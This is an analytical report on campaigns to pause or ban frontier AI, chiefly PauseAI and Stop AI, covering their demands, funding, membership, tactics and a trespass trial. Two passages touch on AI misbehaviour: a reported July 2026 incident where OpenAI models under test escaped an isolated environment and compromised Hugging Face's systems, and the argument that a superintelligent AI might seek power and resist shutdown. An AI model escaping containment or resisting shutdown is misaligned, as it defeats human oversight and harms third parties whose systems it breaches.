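# Campaigns to pause or ban AI, compared with earlier protest against new technologies

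## What the AI campaigns ask for, and how protest movements are studied

Since 2023 several small groups, most of them in the United States and Britain, have campaigned for a halt to the development of the most capable AI systems. PauseAI, started by a Dutch entrepreneur in 2023, organises lawful marches and pickets. Stop AI, started in 2024, blocks the doors of AI companies. Earlier groups also protested against new technologies. English textile workers broke machines in the 1810s, and later campaigns opposed nuclear weapons, nuclear power stations, genetically modified crops, experiments in cooling the climate and weapons that select their own targets. A few of these campaigns won most of what they asked for and others won very little, so they are useful to compare with the AI campaigns, whose outcome is not yet known.

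Sociologists define a social movement as a sustained, organised effort by people outside the ordinary channels of power to bring about or resist a change. Students who picket a laboratory every month fit this definition, but a chief executive who telephones a senator does not. The AI campaigns more or less began with an open letter from professors and billionaires, which falls somewhere between these two cases.

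### Why some people want development to stop

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In March 2023 that was GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, and companies have since released far stronger ones. Engineers train such a system by running enormous quantities of text and other data through a neural network and adjusting its internal numbers until it can write, program and answer questions. Campaigners target training because few companies can do it at the frontier, where it takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of money.

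Superintelligence means AI that would exceed human ability in practically all intellectual work. It does not exist, but the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a 2025 petition from the Future of Life Institute, noted that many leading companies say they aim to build it within a decade. The institute is a non-profit, founded in 2014, that works on large-scale risks from technology. Its petition listed fears ranging from the loss of people's economic value and civil liberties to human extinction.

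The argument for the last of these starts from the fact that engineers do not write a trained network's behaviour line by line and cannot reliably predict it. If a system far more capable than people had aims that differed from theirs, it might gather power to pursue them, and people might be unable to switch it off. Stop AI adds that no experiment could show that such a system would stay safe forever. No technology meets that standard, and the argument depends on the claim that a first failure would be irreversible. The Future of Life Institute supposed in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that the companies would themselves like a pause but felt pressure to keep up with one another. If so, somebody outside would have to stop them all at once.

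In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke out of an isolated environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. The episode is good evidence that a leading company can lose control of a system it is testing, but much weaker evidence about the risk of extinction, which depends on capabilities that nobody has yet observed.

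### The open letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, brought the demand for a halt to a wide public. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every important developer. If the companies did not agree quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, checked by outside auditors, so that new systems would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research and the use of products already on the market could continue.

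The signatories included the AI researcher and Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The letter eventually gathered more than 31,000 signatures. Staff of the Future of Life Institute had written it in consultation with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several organisations; the other signatories first saw it when the institute asked them to sign. The letter leaked onto social media before its planned release, and pranksters or opponents added the names of people who had never agreed to sign.

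Fortune (2023) noted that the letter did not explain how anyone would verify a pause. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, complained that it lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI for two decades, thought six months was far too short and wanted an indefinite halt. In its own answers, the institute suggested using the amount of computation in a training run as a measure of power, and admitted that the governance work it had in mind would take longer than six months. The pause was therefore too short for its purpose, since a laboratory could have complied in full and resumed training before the protocols were finished.

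Researchers in AI ethics objected to the letter's overall framing. Its first footnote cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models, whose four authors did not welcome the association. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported that one of them, Margaret Mitchell, said it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4 and that the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters. On 31 March, the DAIR Institute (2023), a research organisation that studies harms from AI, published a joint reply from the four. They argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" inflates what the products can do and shifts responsibility from companies to machines. They said it also draws attention away from the harm AI companies already do to workers who filter disturbing material for low pay and to artists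 whose work the companies take as training data.

The Future of Life Institute replied the same day, saying that it also cared about present harms and had supported laws against them. The two sides agreed more on remedies than their tone suggests, since both wanted watermarks on synthetic media and liability for developers. They disagreed about which danger deserved the public's attention and whether warnings about superintelligence restrain AI companies or serve as advertising for them, and this dispute has followed the campaigns ever since.

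No industry-wide pause followed. Two months later Altman did sign a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco. The one-sentence statement, which Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) printed in full, was that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A company head could sign it without stopping any work. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025.

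### Pause, ban and regulation

News reports tend to conflate demands that would have very different effects. A pause, or moratorium, halts an activity until stated conditions are met. A ban prohibits an activity with no planned end, and a pre-emptive ban applies to a technology that is not yet in use. Regulation of present uses sets rules for products and the firms that sell them, but does not restrict development.

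PauseAI's October 2024 proposal is a clear example of a conditional pause (PauseAI, 2024). It would stop the training of general systems more powerful than GPT-4 until developers know how to build them safely and can keep them under democratic control. The pause would cover a system if it has more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), if its training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, or if its developers expect it to outperform GPT-4. A treaty would create an international agency to approve large training runs. The pause would not cover narrow systems, such as software that finds tumours in scans.

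Stop AI wants governments to permanently ban the development of general-purpose models and destroy every existing one at or above the level of GPT-4. The group starts from the same figure of 10^25 operations but would lower the cap to 10^12 as a precaution. A modern laptop can perform that many operations in about a second, and the cap, taken literally, would outlaw almost all neural networks.

The DAIR Institute's reply is an example of a call to regulate present uses of AI. It called for companies to disclose their training data and model designs, label synthetic media, and take responsibility for their products' output. A company could meet all of these demands and still train larger models.

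In practice, a pause and a ban can be hard to tell apart. The 2025 petition against superintelligence called for a "prohibition", and Bloomberg covered it under the headline *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). But the prohibition would end once there was broad scientific consensus that the work could be safe, and strong public support, so by the definitions above it is a pause. A conditional pause can still become a ban without anyone voting for one, because its length depends on who decides that the conditions hold. If consensus is required, a determined minority of scientists could prolong the pause. PauseAI also accepts that the problem of controlling advanced AI may have no solution, in which case training should never resume.

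The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar put forward in September 2026 combines a ban with a pause. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban the development and deployment of superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place.

The groups are sensitive about these distinctions. After Transformer published *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, readers who spoke for PauseAI objected that they were not "anti-AI". They said that many of them work in AI and like gadgets, and that they oppose artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at roughly human level across most tasks. The editors amended the article.

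### The sociologists' tools

Anger about a technology is common but rarely leads to a campaign. Whether one forms depends largely on resource mobilisation, the gathering of the money, staff, members and skills a movement needs. The Future of Life Institute could launch its letter worldwide because it had employees, contacts among famous scientists and, as Reuters reported, the Musk Foundation as a major donor. A volunteer group with the same opinions but no paid staff would have struggled to get the letter to Wozniak. Funding can also expose a campaign to criticism, and critics immediately used Musk's against the letter.

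Framing is how a movement defines the problem, who is to blame and what should be done. The 2023 letter and the reply to it framed the same products in competing ways. The institute saw a race towards systems nobody can control, blamed competition between laboratories and proposed a temporary pause. Its critics saw exploitation, blamed profit-seeking firms and called for disclosure and liability. Framing also affects who joins a movement. An illustrator who has lost commissions fits more obviously into the critics' account than into the institute's.

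Political opportunity refers to features of a political system, such as allies in office or divided elites, that make it easier or harder for outsiders to win at a given time. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the Sanders and Casar bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, and President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight. But employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, heads of those companies were asking for some government oversight, and an election was weeks away. Even if the bill fails, a campaign with two sponsors in Congress and a split among its opponents has more political opportunity than PauseAI had in 2023.

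A veto point is a stage in a decision process where one body can stop a project, such as a planning board that can refuse a permit for a data centre. Veto points favour people who want to prevent something, because they need to win at only one. Campaigners who need a new law are at a disadvantage, because they must get it through the House, the Senate and the White House, and the industry can block it at any of them. American companies need no federal licence to train a model, so opponents of frontier AI have no equivalent of the planning board to petition. PauseAI and Sanders propose agencies that would fill that role.

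Movements also depend on luck. A trigger event, usually something bad, suddenly raises public concern and brings a movement recruits. The July 2026 breach at Hugging Face may be one. Sanders's office cited it among the reasons for the bill, and Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* listed it among the incidents that preceded a march of several hundred people.

Many movements contain a group more radical than the rest. Such groups often use direct action, which means obstructing or disrupting a target themselves, for example with a blockade, instead of asking the authorities to act. A radical group can raise or lower support for a more moderate group in the same cause, which is called the radical flank effect. Blockades by Stop AI might make PauseAI seem more reasonable to talk to, or they might lead the public to regard everyone who worries about AI as a crank or a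 menace. PauseAI's American branch appears to fear the second outcome. Transformer reported that when reports of alleged threats by a Stop AI member appeared in late 2025, the branch declared that the two groups did not work together.

### What counts as success, and how one would know

In *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), the American sociologist William Gamson distinguished two kinds of success for a challenging group, acceptance and new advantages. A group gains acceptance when its opponents come to treat it as a legitimate voice for the people it claims to represent, and it wins new advantages when those people get some of what it demanded. Gamson called acceptance without new advantages co-optation, as when a ministry invites campaigners to every consultation but changes nothing. He called new advantages without acceptance pre-emption, as when the ministry grants the demand but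 refuses to meet the campaigners. ControlAI, which lobbies but does not march, persuaded British members of parliament to sign a statement on extinction risk. Their signatures are a measure of acceptance but do not commit parliament to passing a law.

Gamson's two outcomes leave out two other effects that matter for AI. A campaign may change public opinion, or it may influence companies directly, as the 2023 letter tried to do. Stop AI cites polls from 2023 in which 63% of Americans wanted regulators to prevent superintelligence and 72% wanted development to slow down. Those majorities existed before Stop AI did, so the group benefits from them but cannot have created them.

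The same caution applies to laws. A protest's counterfactual influence is the difference between the chance of an outcome with the protest and the chance without it. If a law had a 30% chance of passing without protest and a 45% chance with it, the protest's influence is 15 percentage points. Among 100 countries in that position, all with protests, about 45 would pass the law. Assuming protest didn't stop any country from passing the law, about 30 of those 45 would have passed it anyway, so the chance that protest made the difference in any one of them is about one in three. Protest also raised the chance of passage by 15 points in the other 55 countries, where the campaigners seem to have failed.

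Nobody can observe the 30% directly, and outside events make it hard to estimate. The breach at Hugging Face may have prompted people to join the London march and also influenced legislators who never heard of the march. If Congress one day passes a pause, both the protests and the breach will have come before it, so timing alone won't show whether protest caused it.

Campaigners still often treat the order of events as evidence of cause. Stop AI credits Just Stop Oil, a British group known for roadblocks, with forcing an end to new oil and gas licences in 2024. The roadblocks came first, but the Labour Party won an election that summer with the policy in its manifesto. Crediting the protesters would require evidence that Labour would probably have left the policy out without them. That may be true, but the order of events is not enough to show it.

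Comparing campaigns gives some help if we ask the same questions of each. Who protested, and what did they stand to lose? Was the technology an idea, an experiment, or a machine already earning money? What did the protesters demand, and what tactics did they use? Whom did they target, and could that target grant the demand? What was the result in acceptance, law, public opinion and company conduct, compared with what would probably have happened anyway?

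## PauseAI: a lawful campaign for a pause

Joep Meindertsma, the head of a Dutch software company, put his job on hold in 2023 to campaign against the risk of human extinction from AI. He had first worried about it after reading *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, he founded the group in Utrecht in May 2023 and began with a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Only a handful of people came. The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 had inspired the group's name and its demand.

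PauseAI then timed many of its protests to international summits. Its members stood outside Bletchley Park, in England, during the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023. A week before the Seoul summit of May 2024, they protested in 13 countries, as Gordon reported in *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development* (2024). The group was smaller than that number makes it sound. The Paris protest was the French branch's first meeting, and La Tribune's *A Paris et dans le monde, les inquiets de l'intelligence artificielle* reported that fewer than ten people attended, with almost as many journalists. By October 2026, PauseAI was a confederation with groups in 17 countries, according to a press report republished by the Argentine website Formosa Deportiva.

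National groups have usually begun with one volunteer who handed out flyers or wrote to politicians. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* (2026), Matilda da Rui, a PauseAI staff member, and Maxime Fournes, its chief executive, describe how local groups start in Germany. When a possible organiser turns up in a city, a full-time volunteer travels there, helps to hand out flyers and plans the first event. The new group then joins a monthly call and can ask for ready-made topics for its meetings. Da Rui and Fournes admit that early growth was partly luck, and that groups sometimes folded because one or two people got busy or moved away.

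### One name, several organisations

PauseAI Global is the coordinating body. PauseAI's *Legal Information* describes it as a Dutch charitable foundation, created in February 2024, with an unpaid board of three chaired by Meindertsma. For its first years, about 20 people shared the leadership, and different members of the group came to each meeting. In December 2025, a small paid team led by Fournes replaced them. Fournes had worked in deep learning for about ten years, then spent two years building the French branch without pay.

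The national groups run their own campaigns but accept a common charter, a code of conduct and a set of public positions that they may add to but not contradict. They use the PauseAI name under a licence that the central organisation can revoke. Local organisers pass press enquiries to the national team, and the most important ones go to the global team's communications director. Joseph Miller runs PauseAI UK, one of these national groups. He is an AI safety researcher (someone who studies how to keep AI systems under control) and suspended his doctorate at Oxford to take the role.

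PauseAI US, which Holly Elmore founded and directs, is not part of the federation. It says it needs to be a separate legal entity because it lobbies and has to follow American lobbying law closely. Its 2024 tax return, which Siviq reproduces, gives its purpose as an indefinite global pause, until people can be confident that frontier AI is safe. Da Rui and Fournes call PauseAI US a distinct organisation with a different approach, although PauseAI's website lists Elmore among the heads of its national chapters. Fournes could take the name away from the German branch, but he has no such authority over Elmore, who works in the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are.

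### The proposal, step by step

PauseAI's October 2024 proposal starts with a summit at which governments would negotiate a treaty, which the group wants every member of the United Nations to sign. The treaty would set up an agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Developers would need the agency's approval before training any model above a certain size, and again before releasing it, after testers had tried to make it do dangerous things. The agency would therefore have a power that the IAEA lacks, since the IAEA checks that governments do not divert nuclear material to weapons but does not license reactors.

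Under PauseAI's proposal, training above the level of GPT-4 would resume once developers could guarantee safety, and inspectors would monitor each run while it was under way. PauseAI thinks even a safe superintelligence would be too powerful for one company or country to hold, so it would need strong democratic control. In a later version of the proposal, a large enough coalition of countries could veto the release of such a system. PauseAI UK sees the veto as protection for countries that fear being excluded from the benefits, because they could use it to bargain.

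PauseAI's 2024 text suggests requiring approval for models above one billion parameters, an oddly low threshold that is a thousandth of the size at which its GPT-4 limit begins. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in 2019, and models of that size now run on phones. An agency that took the figure literally would have to license much of ordinary university research. PauseAI offers the figure only as an example, though, and could raise it without changing the rest of the scheme.

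Enforcement would rest on computer chips, because very few companies can make the kind that frontier training needs. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the lithography machines needed to make the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. Inspectors could track chips from the factory onwards, visit data centres, monitor electricity use and reward whistleblowers. This is the most practical part of the plan, since a handful of governments could control new supply. Chips that companies have already bought would be harder to police, because inspectors would first have to find them.

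PauseAI expects this method to become less effective as training gets cheaper. It thinks someone could eventually train a potentially superintelligent model for a few thousand dollars, perhaps on a home computer. For that case, it suggests limiting improvements to chips and the publication of more efficient training algorithms. It says governments could enforce a publication ban in the way they already suppress illegal pornography. This would be much more intrusive than inspecting a few hundred data centres, and PauseAI may struggle to defend censoring computer science papers while seeking scientists' support.

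The group has also changed its position on whether a country should pause alone. In 2024 it wrote that individual countries, especially the United States, should pause at once, though it did not expect such a pause to last long unless other countries joined. In June 2026 da Rui and Fournes wrote that PauseAI asks for a binding treaty and "never a unilateral pause". They fear that people will otherwise hear the demand as an offer to let China win.

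PauseAI UK leaves treaty drafting to specialists such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is one such draft. It proposes a halt mainly because humans might lose control of AI, but points out that people who worry about mass unemployment, misuse or instability between states could also support a halt.

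### Members and money

In June 2026 about 200 people a month, or roughly 50 a week, were applying to volunteer with PauseAI. The rate doubled to about 100 a week after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that July. It reached 681 in the September week when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. The last two figures come from the report in Formosa Deportiva, and trigger events seem to have caused both jumps. But people who apply in a frightening week may never come to a meeting, and da Rui and Fournes had written in June that newcomers were already arriving faster than the federation could absorb them.

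Figures for committed members are smaller. In an undated plan, PauseAI counted more than 2,000 members on its Discord chat server but only a little over 100 volunteers. The French branch, the first to support itself, had more than 100 paying members and employees on its own payroll by mid-2026.

Da Rui and Fournes put PauseAI's budget from 2023 to June 2026 at less than $600,000. The Future of Life Institute spent $17 million in 2024 alone, by Fournes's count. Almost everyone in PauseAI has worked unpaid or for very little. In December 2025 PauseAI appealed for €21,000 to pay at least ten volunteers €175 a month through 2026, so that people with a few hours to spare at weekends could lead a chapter.

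The new paid staff raised the organisation's costs. In June the executive team had enough money to last until October 2026, and a donation then extended that by about two months. Da Rui and Fournes said the organisation needed $300,000 a year to survive. With $1 million they would hire a policy director, a fundraiser, an operations director and two regional organisers, and with $3.5 million they would also buy advertising and employ lobbyists in several countries. The British branch costs about £100,000 a year and had to start raising its own money in the summer of 2026. Most of these numbers come from appeals to donors. The Dutch foundation's first financial year ran from February 2024 to the end of 2025, so its first annual report was not due until mid-2026.

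The Future of Life Institute is PauseAI's largest funder, according to Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). The exact share is unclear, but figures for PauseAI US give some idea of it. A fundraiser that brought in $100,000 covered more than a third of that organisation's 2025 costs, which were therefore below $300,000. The institute's grant notice from May, *PauseAI US* (2026), records an award of $200,000, which would cover more than two-thirds of a year at the 2025 rate of spending.

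### Who joins

There seems to be no published survey or interview study of PauseAI's members, so the description below relies on its leaders' biographies, a few press interviews and volunteers' accounts of themselves. Many of these accounts were posted on LessWrong, an online forum where people have discussed the dangers of AI for years. People who write there are probably closer to AI safety research than the average person at a march.

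The leaders, who include Meindertsma, Fournes, Miller and Elmore, mostly come from software and science. Elmore has a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard and worked on wild animal welfare at a think tank. She has long ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with limited money and time, and that has supplied much of the staff and funding for AI safety. In *AMA PauseAI US needs money ask founder exec dir Holly Elmore*, she says she organised effective altruists at Harvard from 2014 to 2020. She has since become a critic of the movement, but PauseAI's German branch still looks for local organisers among effective altruists.

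Volunteers who describe themselves on LessWrong include a maths teacher and an IT automation worker who helped to found PauseAI Australia. Another, a software developer, heard about the danger on podcasts, attended a PauseAI conference in Brussels and left his job in March 2026 to volunteer full time. La Tribune interviewed an 18-year-old mathematics student at the small Paris protest, and the three marchers Yeni Şafak quoted in London were 24, 33 and 60. Most early volunteers had never campaigned for anything, according to da Rui and Fournes. PauseAI UK considers this an advantage, because newcomers interest journalists and may appeal to people who dislike activists.

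The Australian maths teacher estimated that about half of the people who join PauseAI care much less about extinction than about other risks or grievances. PauseAI's branches made use of these other concerns in a 2026 campaign called "AI is not just coming for your job", which starts with the fear of unemployment and then moves on to catastrophe. Six partner organisations joined the campaign in France.

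Da Rui and Fournes would rather recruit through friends than through the news. They cite sociologist Doug McAdam's 1986 study of people who applied to join Freedom Summer, a dangerous civil rights campaign in Mississippi in 1964. All the applicants believed in the cause. Those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in having more organising experience and more ties to other participants. PauseAI therefore trains organisers to recruit and train people they know. But the hundreds who signed up in September 2026 came because of a news story, and if McAdam's result carries over, they are the recruits most likely to drop out.

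### Voters, not blockades

Da Rui and Fournes explain their strategy with an imaginary member of the European Parliament. A ControlAI lobbyist gives her an excellent briefing on the risks of AI. She believes it but does nothing, because no voter has ever mentioned the subject to her and she would lose a lot by fighting the industry. Da Rui and Fournes say they encountered a real case in Brussels in February 2026, when Saskia Bricmont, a member of the parliament, agreed with PauseAI but asked for more public support. They think PauseAI's job is to rally voters, while ControlAI and others can brief politicians.

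Critics pointed out that the US administration had banned Fable, one of Anthropic's models, although no mass movement had demanded it. Fournes conceded that policymakers sometimes act without a public constituency. But he maintained that a lasting international pause, which would hurt both a rich industry and governments that want to lead in AI, needs one. He added that a new president can reverse a predecessor's overnight decision just as quickly.

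The main tactic is therefore to have constituents contact their legislators. The founders of PauseAI Australia say that one of them took about six hours to write his first email to a politician and was badly unprepared for his first meeting, where an aide claimed that no constituent had ever raised AI. The branch now shares sample emails and compares the replies, and new volunteers can bring an experienced one to meetings. The German branch has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag. PauseAI UK, which takes the American sugar lobby as one of its models, would like 20 volunteers in each constituency who could all visit their MP together.

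PauseAI Global also has an online tool that lets a supporter send a personalised email to a representative in under a minute. Da Rui and Fournes use a test from the sociologist Charles Tilly, who thought that movements impress politicians through their worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. An email that takes a minute to send shows very little commitment, so supporters have to send many of them to impress a politician. PauseAI US reports 194 meetings with lawmakers and more than 5,000 calls and emails, from over 50 local groups in 25 states. If all the calls and emails had gone to Congress, each member would have received only about nine, so the meetings probably had more influence.

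Elmore's group, PauseAI US, thinks its work is worthwhile even if it doesn't win a treaty. It expects most of its effect to come from shifting the Overton window, the range of policies that the public and politicians treat as acceptable. If people hear a straightforward demand to stop, strict regulation may look moderate. The group is counting on a positive radical flank effect, in which its more radical demand helps groups that lobby for milder laws.

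PauseAI protests only within the law. Elmore told Goldman that she had thrown out the future founders of Stop AI because they wanted to break the law. Fournes calls tactics such as gluing oneself to a road "extremely counterproductive". He expects the wider public to react against them and the companies to use them to portray the whole movement as criminal. Da Rui and Fournes treat marches as a way to show politicians how many voters care. Every member of the federation signs the code of conduct, and Elmore says her organisation vets volunteers and keeps tight control of its message. The global Discord server is open to the public without vetting, and the man charged with attacking Sam Altman's home had posted there.

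Fournes doubts that pressure on companies could end the race. Like the Future of Life Institute, he and da Rui think that some companies keep going for fear of their rivals, but they consider others reckless, and only a rule that binds everyone would restrain both kinds. Yet PauseAI (2026) announced its London march that February as a demand that the heads of AI companies publicly support a pause. This demand is compatible with Fournes's doubts if its aim is to get a public statement rather than a halt, since an executive who has said he would stop if everyone else did is in a weaker position to lobby against a treaty. However, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argued that such hedged requests can rally only a limited number of people.

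PauseAI also prepares for moments when the public suddenly pays attention. It first used its system for alerting volunteers in 2026, when Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos. After Coxon resigned, Fournes published an appeal, *Crunch Time is Now*, asking people in AI safety to drop everything for a few days and call journalists and legislators, including conservatives. The appeal gave each country its own request. Americans were to ask President Trump to negotiate a pause with Xi Jinping, for which he might win a Nobel Peace Prize, and Britons were to ask Andy Burnham to announce a treaty summit. Each request was for a single leader who could act quickly, which suits a group that expects public attention to last only a few days.

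### Objections from people who share the fear

Many people who work on AI safety believe that AI could kill everyone and still keep away from PauseAI. A member of CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, called this puzzling in the discussion under the post by da Rui and Fournes. He thinks PauseAI deserves funding, and he pointed out that surveys found support for a slowdown and that many famous people signed the Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence, while PauseAI got far less support for a similar demand. He suspected that PauseAI had a poor reputation. Fournes answered that the institute has vastly more money and better contacts. He also acknowledged that people like Yoshua Bengio deliberately keep some distance from PauseAI to protect a position in the middle. Bengio had signed the 2023 call for a pause, so he can hardly object to the demand itself. If Fournes is right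 about his motives, associating with protesters can weaken a scientist's position in the middle, and more money for PauseAI would not change that.

A contributor to *What are some criticisms of PauseAI*, a discussion among effective altruists, argued that the problem is timing. He said AI campaigners are copying the climate movement's methods without the scientific consensus that movement could point to, and that a blockade outside an AI company would only make them look like cartoon prophets of doom. PauseAI does not blockade anything, but the point about consensus applies to a lawful picket too. PauseAI can only reply that experts might take longer to agree than the companies need to build superintelligence. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* reported that many people find a global pause politically unpalatable while AGI may still be far off and AI can do a lot of good, and it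 offered a conditional treaty instead.

The dispute over allies inside AI companies is more personal. Elmore tells people who believe AI might destroy humanity that it is wrong to work for a company that builds it, and she criticises campaigners who stay on friendly terms with those companies. She attacked one campaigner for going to a conference that Anthropic employees also attended. He wrote that he would never give PauseAI US money while she was there, and that he had asked both PauseAI organisations to distance themselves from the attacks but both had refused. A member of her staff replied that the organisation's priority was meetings with congressional offices, and agreed with Elmore that working for these companies is wrong. Another reader thought she was useful because she makes people uncomfortable.

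PauseAI has a practical interest in how this dispute turns out. Around the time Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the group received more sign-ups in one week than in a typical three months before the summer. Public reproach might push other researchers to resign, or it might convince them that campaigners are their enemies. Nobody has measured which happens more often. Fournes cannot stay out of the argument by saying that the two PauseAI organizations are legally separate, because most people who hear the name will not know there are two.

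Other critics worry that a successful movement could be captured. One commenter relayed the argument that skilled political operators usually take over public anger that amateurs have stirred up, as with the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created to restrain the American railroads and which the railroads arguably ended up using against their competitors. AI companies might likewise accept a "pause" administered by their own panel, then exempt their own research. Fournes replied that a movement with one precise demand is harder to capture than a vague one. As an example of the movement's defences, an Australian volunteer said that when he proposed guidelines for ethical investment in AI companies, a colleague with experience in climate campaigning warned within minutes that firms could use them for greenwashing. A precise demand makes betrayal easier to spot, but it would not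 stop a government from announcing a weak treaty and calling it a pause.

Supporters have also complained of drift. One who attended the London march in February 2026 noticed that PauseAI's speaker never mentioned extinction. He also disputed da Rui and Fournes's claim that, at an assembly after the march, people worried about present harms had decided for themselves to support a pause. He was there and saw nobody change their mind, and the organisers had agreed on the demand beforehand. This is one person's recollection, but it is a reason to be cautious about the group's accounts of its own success.

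A potential donor who liked the strategy asked why he should fund it in countries that do not build frontier AI. Almost all frontier AI is built in the United States and China, but PauseAI Global has no organised presence in Asia, and the American branch is not part of it. Volunteers answered that smaller countries could propose a treaty without appearing to surrender to either rival, and that Australians can't lobby Congress in any case. The donor guessed that a treaty was three times as likely to succeed if it started with American policymakers as with Australian ones, but admitted that he had no evidence for the number. On his guess, a donation to Elmore's American branch would achieve more unless PauseAI Global could use the money three times as effectively.

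Reliance on a few funders makes all of this less secure. If the Future of Life Institute declined to renew one grant, PauseAI US could have to make large cuts. Opponents can also describe the protesters as the institute's protest arm, much as critics used Musk's money against the 2023 letter. Elmore's views on Anthropic put some donors off, although one reader counted them in her favour because he expected Anthropic's employees to give heavily to most other AI safety groups but not to hers. Da Rui and Fournes want a professional fundraiser so that PauseAI is never again "one grant away from closing", and they point to the paying members in France. A hundred subscriptions would help but would not replace a $200,000 grant. If the money runs out, Fournes plans to return PauseAI to the volunteers who ran it before December 2025.

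## Stop AI: blockades, a trial and the question of violence

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter belonged to PauseAI until they argued for breaking the law and Holly Elmore expelled them. In 2024 they founded Stop AI, which works from Oakland, across the bay from OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. Kirchner was an electrical engineer in his twenties. Reichstadter, a father of two and about 18 years older, had a long record of civil disobedience. UnHerd (2026) reported that in April 2022 he held a two-week hunger strike outside the offices of the mayor of Miami-Dade County to draw attention to climate change. That June he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's decision on abortion, and said in a video from the bridge that "civil resistance works".

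Stop AI is small, although nobody seems to have published a membership figure. About 20 supporters, most dressed in red, stood on the steps of San Francisco's City Hall on the morning in 2026 when one of its organisers, Wynd Kaufmyn, was due in court. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* described the event as poorly attended and reported that no other news outlet had come. Kaufmyn blamed the short notice and thought many more people were watching the livestream. She is a 69-year-old retired teacher who once organised for a union at the City College of San Francisco. Both she and Reichstadter had campaigned for other causes before, unlike most of PauseAI's early volunteers, but two people are too few to show whether this is true of the rest of the group.

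Stop AI's leadership changed almost completely in 2025. By November, Matthew Hall, also known as Yakko, was interim leader, and by April 2026 five people shared the job. The group says it removed both founders during 2025. Reichstadter apparently stayed involved, since he spoke at Kaufmyn's press conference in 2026 and Gazetteer SF described him as a current affiliate.

Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban also puts it at odds with much of the AI safety community, where many researchers are looking for ways to control very capable systems. If Stop AI is right that nobody could ever show such a system to be safe, that research cannot succeed and may give companies an excuse to keep building them. Reichstadter held his 2025 hunger strike outside Anthropic, which presents itself as unusually careful about safety. Some researchers have helped Stop AI anyway. David Krueger, an AI researcher who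 founded the non-profit Evitable, spoke at Kaufmyn's press conference, and Stuart Russell, who signed the 2023 call for a pause, testified at her trial.

### The blockade of February 2025

Since 2024 the police have arrested several Stop AI members at blockades of AI companies' offices and at other protests. Kaufmyn was the first to stand trial in San Francisco, for a blockade on 22 February 2025. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering With Business*, protesters chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters and sat down in front of it. OpenAI called the police, who told the protesters that they were on private property and could continue protesting if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. They refused, so the officers issued citations and cut the chain.

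In *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins*, Levy dated the blockade to 2024 and wrote that the protesters had wanted to stop employees from going to work. The date prosecutors gave was a Saturday, when most offices have few employees in them. Either way, the blockade could not have interrupted model training, which happens in data centres elsewhere.

Levy reported that three members, including Reichstadter, faced charges. Kaufmyn was charged with four misdemeanours, the less serious class of crime in American law: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with one, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse at the scene of a riot. She could have received up to a year in jail.

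The defence wanted Sam Altman to testify, and in November 2025 a member of its team served him with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre with the basketball coach Steve Kerr. This got far more national news coverage than the blockade had. The court quashed the subpoena in December, but Kaufmyn still hoped to have it reissued. When she explained why she had blocked the doors, she cited Altman's remark that the worst case for AI was "lights out for all of us".

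### The necessity defence

Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to argue necessity, a defence that excuses a crime if the defendant committed it to prevent something worse. The textbook example is a hiker who breaks into a cabin to survive a blizzard. California's standard jury instructions require the defendant to prove that each of six things is more likely than not to be true.

She must first have acted in an emergency, to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to herself or someone else. Extinction is certainly bad enough, but the emergency is hard to show, because nobody can say when a dangerous system will exist, and nothing in particular was about to happen at OpenAI that Saturday. Campaigners reply that the last chance to prevent the harm may come long before anyone can see it. That is a reasonable argument about policy, but courts generally require the danger to be close at hand.

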